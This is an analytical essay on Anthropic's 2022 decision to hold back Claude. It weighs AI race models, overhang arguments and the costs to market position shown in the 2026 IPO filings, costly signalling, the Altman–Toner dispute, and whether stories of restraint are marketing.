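When teams know each other's capabilities, a close race becomes far more dangerous and a lopsided one becomes safer. In this example, the added danger outweighs the added safety on average, so secrecy helps. If neither team knew even its own capability, the chance of disaster would be zero, because neither would expect to gain enough from skimping on safety. But Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy does not always help. With both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, their formulas give a 67% chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

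The model also assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a chance of winning that depends on the size of the lead. If the two teams' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first team wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A team that leads by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and almost 100% when *m* is 60. When *m* is low, a team has little reason to cut corners, even if it knows its rival is close, because doing so adds little to its chance of winning.

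In one example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer. They expect *m* to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when developers must search widely for something that works. Language models improve fairly predictably with scale, which suggests a high *m*. Their developers may therefore have a reason to hide progress that would not apply to someone trying a completely new approach.

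Their historical cases include one in which secrecy backfired. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his country's missile production, and the United States Air Force overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Wrongly believing it was behind, the United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden and did not prompt its rivals to start their own. The authors chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

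The case of Claude in 2022 may have been more like the missile race than like South Africa's secret programme. OpenAI's staff had reportedly heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot, but they could not try it or see its launch plan. They might have thought it was closer to release than it was.

Neither model can produce a value for *D*. Each team's capability is fixed, so a launch cannot attract investment, teach engineers anything or bring in new competitors. The models address the decline in safety standards that OpenAI included in acceleration risk, but not timelines. They also assume the race has one winner, while several companies have sold similar chatbots since 2023. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly relax this assumption by letting the loser's precautions affect the outcome too. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each side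 bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness.

Withholding a model might also help by keeping a less advanced competitor behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, concludes that when the states are only moderately hostile, the weaker one uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. If companies behave similarly, keeping a weaker company from copying a model might prevent a dangerous launch rather than only delay it.

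### Whether a delay only stores up faster progress

Slowing progress now may lead to faster progress later. If investors stay away because they underestimate language models, the easy improvements remain available, and developers will make them quickly once the money arrives. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano calls such a neglected area "dry tinder". He guesses that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, though he considers anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. He also values an extra day later about twice as much as an extra day now, because researchers could then study the dangerous systems themselves.

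The same trade-off applies in reverse to a developer that holds back. Suppose that withholding a model slows progress by 10 days, and the field later makes up a fraction *r* of them. If later days are worth twice as much, the net gain, measured in days at today's value, is 10 − 2 × 10*r*. With *r* at 0, the gain is 10 days, and with *r* at 0.9, there is a net loss of 8 days. With *r* at 0.5, the gain is zero, so by Christiano's central estimates a developer would achieve nothing by delaying, even if it slowed its rivals.

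Those estimates may not fit a chatbot, because Christiano was writing about agents, which he thought were attracting too little investment compared with the models inside them. He expected the fraction *r* to be well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing power, which means that speeding them up now leads to more acceleration later. If *r* is −0.5, a 10-day delay is worth 20 days. A boom adds to the supply of chips for years if it leads manufacturers to build new factories, but it leaves fewer chips for later if companies mainly buy existing ones. Withholding a model is therefore more useful if the launch would have financed factories.

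OpenAI has made a related argument about computing power. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it wrote that many of its staff considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The longer developers wait to build human-level AI, the more chips they will have when they do, and the more suddenly it may improve. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that a ban on large training runs would directly increase this surplus of computing power, called an overhang. It also warns that the argument might not hold over long enough periods.

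OpenAI's overhang argument is a better argument against pausing training than against keeping a finished model private. Anthropic withheld Claude, but this did not stop anyone from training models or using chips. If an August launch would have led companies to order more chips, withholding Claude left slightly fewer available later, which reduces the overhang.

Withholding models can increase another kind of overhang, the gap between what AI can do and what the public thinks it can do. Christiano attributes ChatGPT's impact to this gap closing suddenly. Anthropic's three-month delay probably widened it only a little, since people had already been underestimating language models for years. A company that keeps several generations of models for internal use could widen it much more.

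Some of Christiano's opponents expect instead that investment today will attract more investment later, in which case a delay would keep its value or even become more valuable. Christiano disagreed but admitted that the issue was not completely straightforward. The two sides could test their views by comparing industries or countries that had an early AI boom with similar ones that had a later boom, to see how their AI spending differs after several years.

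### Public warning and learning from use

ChatGPT also alerted people who might slow AI down. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic* that it alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years. In July 2023, Amodei told US senators that AI powerful enough to cause large-scale destruction could exist as soon as 2025. If Anthropic had started the boom by releasing Claude in August 2022, that hearing might have taken place in the spring of 2023.

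An earlier warning is useful only if it gives governments more time before AI becomes dangerous. If a delay pushes back both the boom and the hearing by three months, governments have just as long to react after the boom begins. But if developers keep improving their models privately during those months, the models will be more advanced when governments start to react. The value of an earlier warning therefore depends on how much progress continues without a launch, and a good deal continued at Anthropic and OpenAI.

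Christiano made what he called a wild guess that sharing information about AI's abilities does 5 to 10 times as much good as the harm it does by speeding up AI development. He expected a realistic improvement in public understanding to reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent. One of his reasons was that people who build language models already know roughly what the models can do, so the information mostly helps outsiders. Developers also underestimate their own systems, and may then take too few precautions. The benefit depends on governments and companies acting on what they learn.

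His argument supports sharing information, which a developer can do without releasing a model. Anthropic could have shown Claude to officials in 2022 or published safety test results. This would have given the government some warning without giving rivals any outputs to copy, although a public demonstration would still have shown competitors what to aim for. A private briefing reduces that risk but may be less persuasive. Most people paid attention to language models only when they could use one themselves.

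Public alarm may not lead to regulation either. The critic who debated Christiano expected large companies to resist rules once they were racing. Another participant replied that large companies might welcome rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow, and that a sudden run of breakthroughs could make voters more willing to support regulation. Either reaction is plausible, so alarming the public is not enough to make an early launch a public service.

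OpenAI's main argument for gradual deployment is that developers learn by releasing less powerful systems first. Its use of flagged ChatGPT answers is a small example of this. OpenAI wants to avoid situations in which the world has "one shot to get it right". *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response on Astral Codex Ten, explains that this approach is appealing because people can solve technical and political problems more easily when change is gradual and they have actual AI systems to think about.

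The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that learning from products in use also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check what the argument justifies. Learning from use requires a developer to release models in manageable steps, but not to release each one as soon as possible. A three-month wait postpones the lessons by only three months. Waiting has a greater disadvantage if the developer skips a generation, so that the public moves straight from a weak model to a very strong one. Even then, the developer could learn something from a restricted release, though a few hundred approved users will find fewer problems than millions of public users would.

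### Documents that could settle the question

The best evidence would be dated plans from inside the rival companies. A Google roadmap from October 2022 would show when the company expected to offer a chatbot before it had seen ChatGPT. If the planned date was March 2023, ChatGPT changed little, and an earlier Claude launch might have changed little too. If Google had planned nothing before 2024, ChatGPT brought Google's chatbot forward by at least nine months. Comparing the October roadmap with the January 2023 version would show which projects received more staff and computing power, and which only got a new launch date.

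The most useful document from OpenAI would be a schedule for ChatGPT from just before staff began to hear about Claude. If the launch was then planned for early 2023 and was moved to November 2022 soon after the rumours began, that would support the idea that they hastened it, especially if staff named Anthropic as the reason in a message. If the launch was already planned for November, that would almost rule out the idea. For GPT-4, a list of the tests and fixes still unfinished each month would show how long OpenAI needed, and records of when rivals approved their next large training runs would help to estimate *f*.

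Such documents sometimes become public. Musk's lawsuit revealed Altman's email about releasing a model before Stability AI did, and other cases could reveal launch schedules or board minutes. Companies could also give their records to an independent historian after a few years, when the plans no longer have commercial value. Good records would replace the largest guesses in these calculations with dates, but the effect of an August launch by Anthropic would remain uncertain because no company had a plan for responding to a chatbot it did not expect.

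## What holding back cost in market position and influence

Amodei said on Kamath's podcast that keeping Claude private in 2022 was "very commercially expensive" because it had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, NDTV reported. Perrigo had written in 2024 that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The delay also affected how much attention other developers and governments gave the company, partly in its favour.

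### Where the estimate of billions comes from

Amodei based his judgment on ChatGPT's success and gave no figure for the loss. Perrigo gave a rough size but no source or calculation. Amodei knows Anthropic's accounts better than any outsider, but those accounts can't show what an earlier launch would have earned.

"Billions" is hard to justify as lost sales. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion in 2023. (Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.) Even if OpenAI had earned at that rate all year, Anthropic would have had to win all of OpenAI's customers to make $2 billion.

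A loss in the company's value could reach billions much more easily. OpenAI had a reported valuation of $29 billion in January 2023. Suppose launching first would have raised Anthropic's chance of taking OpenAI's place by 10 percentage points, an invented figure. Waiting then cost Anthropic an expected 0.1 × $29 billion = $2.9 billion. With OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the same calculation gives about $85 billion.

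The true chance may have been well below 10%, because Anthropic lacked the money for a mass-market launch. Releasing Claude with a waiting list might have created public demand that OpenAI then met. But ChatGPT stayed ahead of Google's chatbot for years, although Google had more money and a far larger audience, so being first evidently helped a lot.

### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2022

Many of Anthropic's figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Financial Express summarises the company's accounts in *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and lists its earlier funding rounds in *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. American rules require a prospectus to include audited yearly accounts, but the quarterly figures need not be audited. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures are harder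 to check. The latest come from September reports by Bloomberg and by Axios, which cited unnamed sources.

In the table, A marks audited accounts, C a company's own statement, and P press reports, mostly from unnamed sources or leaked documents.

| Measure | Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users or customers | Early 2023 | More than 30 million ChatGPT users (P) | A few business partners testing Claude (C) |
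| Users or customers | Latest | 800 million a week, October 2025 (C) | More than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year each, September 2026 (C) |
| Revenue for the year | 2022 | Just under $30 million (P) | None from Claude |
| Revenue for the year | 2025 | No public accounts | $4.59 billion (A) |
| Annualised revenue | End of 2024 | About $6 billion (C) | About $1 billion (C) |
| Annualised revenue | End of 2025 | More than $20 billion (C) | About $9 billion, as projected that September (C) |
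| Annualised revenue | Autumn 2026 | Nearly $70 billion (P) | About $68 billion, four times third-quarter revenue (C) |
| Valuation | Early 2023 | About $29 billion (P) | About $4 billion (P) |
| Valuation | Spring 2026 | $852 billion (C) | $965 billion (C) |
| Valuation | Late 2026 | About $1.4 trillion, sought in September (P) | About $1.5 trillion, at November's offer price |
| Money raised | By the end of 2022 | At least $1 billion, from Microsoft (C) | About $700 million (C) |
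| Money raised | 2025 | Up to $40 billion in March (C) | $16.5 billion in two rounds (C) |
| Money raised | 2026 | $122 billion in March (C) | $95 billion by May, then $107.3 billion in November (C) |

A fast-growing company's annualised revenue can be much higher than its actual revenue for the year. Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026) quotes a report that put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $10 billion, more than twice the audited figure. The $10 billion figure was probably the annualised rate at the end of the year.

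At the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about six times Anthropic's. A year later it was roughly twice as large, and by autumn 2026 the two were about level. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic might well pass OpenAI within a year, according to Fortune (2026). The funding round of May 2026 put Anthropic's valuation above OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the stock closed its first day of trading at just over $97.

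Anthropic caught up by selling to businesses and programmers rather than by winning over the public. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said that most of Anthropic's revenue came through its API, mainly from companies that put Claude into their own products. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) credits Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, with helping the company overtake OpenAI.

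### Why the comparison does not give the cost

The cost of waiting is the difference between Anthropic's actual position and the one it would have had after an earlier launch, which the table's comparison with OpenAI does not measure. OpenAI had more staff, more money and access to Microsoft's computers before either company released a chatbot. Anthropic's later success also had causes unrelated to its decision to wait in 2022, above all models that programmers liked. Those models might have sold just as well if Claude had launched that summer.

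Waiting may have helped Anthropic by pushing it towards business customers. Singh's *Anthropic*, a magazine article from the week of the share offering, describes how the workspace company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo tested Claude for months before its launch in March 2023. People could use Claude in products they already had, without choosing it over ChatGPT. A company with tens of millions of free users to serve might have had less time for such customers, though Anthropic could have sought them without waiting.

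Losing the consumer market still hurts a company that sells to businesses. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home persuade their employers to buy it. OpenAI has far more individual users who might do this for ChatGPT. Anthropic also depends more on a few buyers than a consumer company would. Its five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

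Anthropic's reputation for caution also made it harder to raise money. According to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table*, venture capital firms turned the company down for years because they disliked its unusual structure and thought it cared more about safety than sales. Keeping Claude private may have confirmed that impression, but so would much else about the company. The boom after ChatGPT then made it easier for every AI developer, including Anthropic, to raise money. Any estimate of what Anthropic lost by letting OpenAI go first should subtract what it gained from that boom.

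### What Anthropic tells investors about delay

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it depends on frequent releases. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), new models drive customers' use of its products and therefore its revenue, and a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". TechCentral.ie reported in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

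Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). So models under six months old brought in at least $13.6 billion that quarter. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, it would have no models that new. It wouldn't lose all of that revenue, because many customers would keep using the older models. But most customers pay by usage, so they could easily switch to a rival with a better model.

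Anthropic also tells investors that releasing a model too early can be expensive, because it may discover dangerous abilities only after launch and then have to withdraw or retrain the model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning that the company regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and may judge wrongly. Anthropic does not know whether its spending on safety will pay off. Both waiting and launching can lose investors money, and the warnings give them little idea how Anthropic would choose.

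Singh and Mowshowitz drew different impressions of that choice from the prospectus. Singh writes that the founders have told investors they are prepared to make the 2022 decision again. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Both may be right, since holding back one dangerous model is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing all development while rivals carry on.

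On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, in a message quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

New shareholders cannot force Anthropic to release a model. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, elects four of the seven directors. Sharma argued in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) that investors should test whether the power to pause a release would remain after a missed revenue target.

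Anthropic's spending commitments may limit how long it could delay a release. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It has to pay most of this even if its revenue falls. At the end of September, before the share offering, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover almost two years of payments at that rate. A delay of a few months therefore would not bankrupt Anthropic, but a longer one could become unaffordable because the company has ordered computing power on the assumption that sales will keep growing.

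Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down. In the launch announcement, it said its call for a slower pace applied to future models able to automate AI research completely, not to current ones, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. This is consistent with the essay's concern about rapid progress, but it also postpones the part of the promise that would require the greatest sacrifice.

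### The delay as a costly signal

Some researchers thought that Anthropic had gained credibility from what it lost in 2022. In *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner asked how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. They recommended sending costly signals, which involve a sacrifice that someone insincere would not make.

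They describe four kinds of signal, which differ in when and whether the sender pays:

| Kind | When the sender pays | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public promise | Promising not to release a model without certain tests |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building an expensive testing centre |
| Installment costs | Later, and over time | Giving up sales for as long as a model stays private |
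| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may earn the money back | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

Imbrie and colleagues treated the Claude delay as an installment cost because Anthropic lost nothing on the day it decided to wait, but lost possible revenue each month until it launched Claude. In their account, accepting those losses made the company's commitment to safety more credible, and its aim was to promote better norms rather than to win a larger market share later. They contrasted the delay with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. Researchers welcomed the card, but Imbrie and colleagues thought it had failed as a broader signal because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They wrote that the launch appeared to have spurred "frantic corner-cutting" at other companies.

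A simple calculation shows when such a signal is informative. Let *L* be the sales a company expects to lose by waiting, *R* what a reputation for restraint is worth to it, and *V* the value it places on avoiding a race. A company that does not care about a race sets *V* at zero and waits only if *R* is greater than *L*. A company that does care waits if *R* + *V* is greater than *L*. Waiting therefore distinguishes the two companies only when

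*R* < *L* < *R* + *V*

Suppose *L* is $100 million, *R* is $50 million and *V* is $80 million. The careful company gains 50 + 80 − 100 = $30 million by waiting, while the careless one would lose 100 − 50 = $50 million, so only the careful one waits. If the reputation (*R*) were worth $120 million, both would wait, and outsiders couldn't tell from the delay which company was careful.

The relevant loss is the one Anthropic expected in the summer of 2022, rather than the one it discovered after ChatGPT succeeded. OpenAI's own staff greatly underestimated how many people would try ChatGPT. Amodei may have expected more of Claude than OpenAI's staff expected of ChatGPT, but he probably did not think he was giving up the fastest-growing consumer product in history, so the sacrifice he knowingly made was smaller than the one he now describes.

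*Decoding Intentions* also casts doubt on whether the signal reached many people. Anthropic explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website, where most people missed it. The document appeared in March 2023, when the company was about to launch Claude, so outsiders could not have seen the sacrifice as it happened. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* advises governments to consider whether, how and through which channels to reveal their AI capabilities.

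An installment cost is also evidence of what a company has already done, and it does not bind the company afterwards. Anthropic had made no binding commitment, and a year after explaining the delay it advertised Claude 3 Opus as the best model available. Anyone who took the 2022 delay as a promise about later models mistook an installment cost for a binding commitment.

### Altman's dispute with Toner

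Toner was also a member of OpenAI's board. According to a November 2023 report in The New York Times, Altman complained to her that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. He told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her. He considered the paper dangerous to OpenAI, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended it as an academic study of how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies developing AI.

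Altman had a reasonable point about the weight of Toner's words, since a regulator could quote a director who thought a competitor had behaved better. But as directors of a non-profit, OpenAI's board members owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. Toner could argue that honest research on AI safety served that mission, even if it embarrassed the company.

The dispute soon put Toner's board seat in question, and The New York Times reported that senior OpenAI leaders discussed whether to remove her. According to The New Yorker, Altman approached other directors individually about replacing her, and after comparing notes, some of them felt he had misrepresented their views to one another. A person familiar with Altman's side told the magazine that he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to push her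 out.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The paper contributed to the breakdown but probably did not cause it. Toner has said the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman when the argument about her seat began. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

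Anthropic's reputation also mattered during those five days. Reuters and The Information reported that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and that he declined. The directors had other reasons to consider him, since he had led research at OpenAI, but they were still willing to consider putting the company under the head of a competitor that had let OpenAI launch first.

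### What OpenAI gained by going first

A company that launches first can shape what people expect from a new kind of product. ChatGPT was a free, general chatbot, and rivals responded with general chatbots of their own. If Anthropic had launched first with a waiting list and published safety tests, some rivals might have followed that example. Others might have launched sooner, as Amodei feared.

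OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT also made Altman famous. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) describes him as the public face of the AI revolution and a "globe-trotting ambassador". He testified to the US Senate in May 2023, ten weeks before Amodei did. ChatGPT had alerted lawmakers to AI, and Anthropic could not have done that with a model it kept private.

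But Anthropic gained access to senior policymakers without a popular product. On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met Amodei and the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. ChatGPT had prompted the meeting, and Anthropic was included even though it had held Claude back and launched it only seven weeks earlier.

Many people who worried about AI risk found Amodei more credible than other executives who gave similar warnings, and Perrigo attributes this partly to the decision to hold back Claude. Its effect on politicians is less clear. Few people knew about the decision when Congress first paid attention to AI, and a senator would have had little reason to trust Amodei's account of his own restraint.

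The evidence does not suggest that Anthropic's recruitment suffered for long. The investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Some probably wanted to work for a more cautious company, while others may have wanted shares in a smaller one that was growing faster. Anthropic's staff grew from about 50 in 2022 to about 5,300 in September 2026. However, a reputation for restraint can attract people who will leave, and say why, if they think the company no longer deserves it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, resigned within months because he thought AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

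### Whether stories of restraint are marketing

Critics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating danger to make their products seem powerful, including when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC in 2026 that some AI researchers' warnings might be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI neared stock market listings. An essay on the website The State of AI similarly describes Anthropic's willingness to name the dangers as part of its brand, and calls it commercially useful to warn about a technology while building it faster.

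The usual reply is that Anthropic really did give up months of possible sales and a chance at the consumer market in 2022, whereas a marketing campaign would normally aim to win customers. This is a good answer to the claim that the restraint was fake, but a weaker one to the claim that Anthropic had commercial motives, because companies often accept an early loss to build a valuable brand. In the terms used above, the critics think *R* was greater than *L*.

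The evidence from 2022 is mostly against critics who say Anthropic held back as a publicity stunt. Venture capitalists saw the company's interest in safety as a defect, so a reputation for restraint was worth little to them. Anthropic also did almost nothing to publicise the decision, and Imbrie and colleagues criticised it for failing to make its restraint visible.

The critics have a stronger case against the later retellings. Anthropic gives up nothing by repeating the story, and a reputation for caution is much more valuable to it now because it sells to large companies that worry about unreliable software. Amodei gave his fullest public account in February 2026, the month Anthropic raised $30 billion. The timing may be a coincidence, and the story can be true even if telling it helps the company.

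Jack Clark, another co-founder, told Perrigo in 2024 that the company's "essential bet" was that "a safer technology makes more money". If he is right, Anthropic can be more cautious than its critics expect, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it is acting out of caution or commercial interest. The prospectus makes this slightly easier, because Anthropic is legally liable if its warnings mislead investors and must now publish its revenue every quarter. The next time it says that a delay was expensive, investors can compare its sales before and after.
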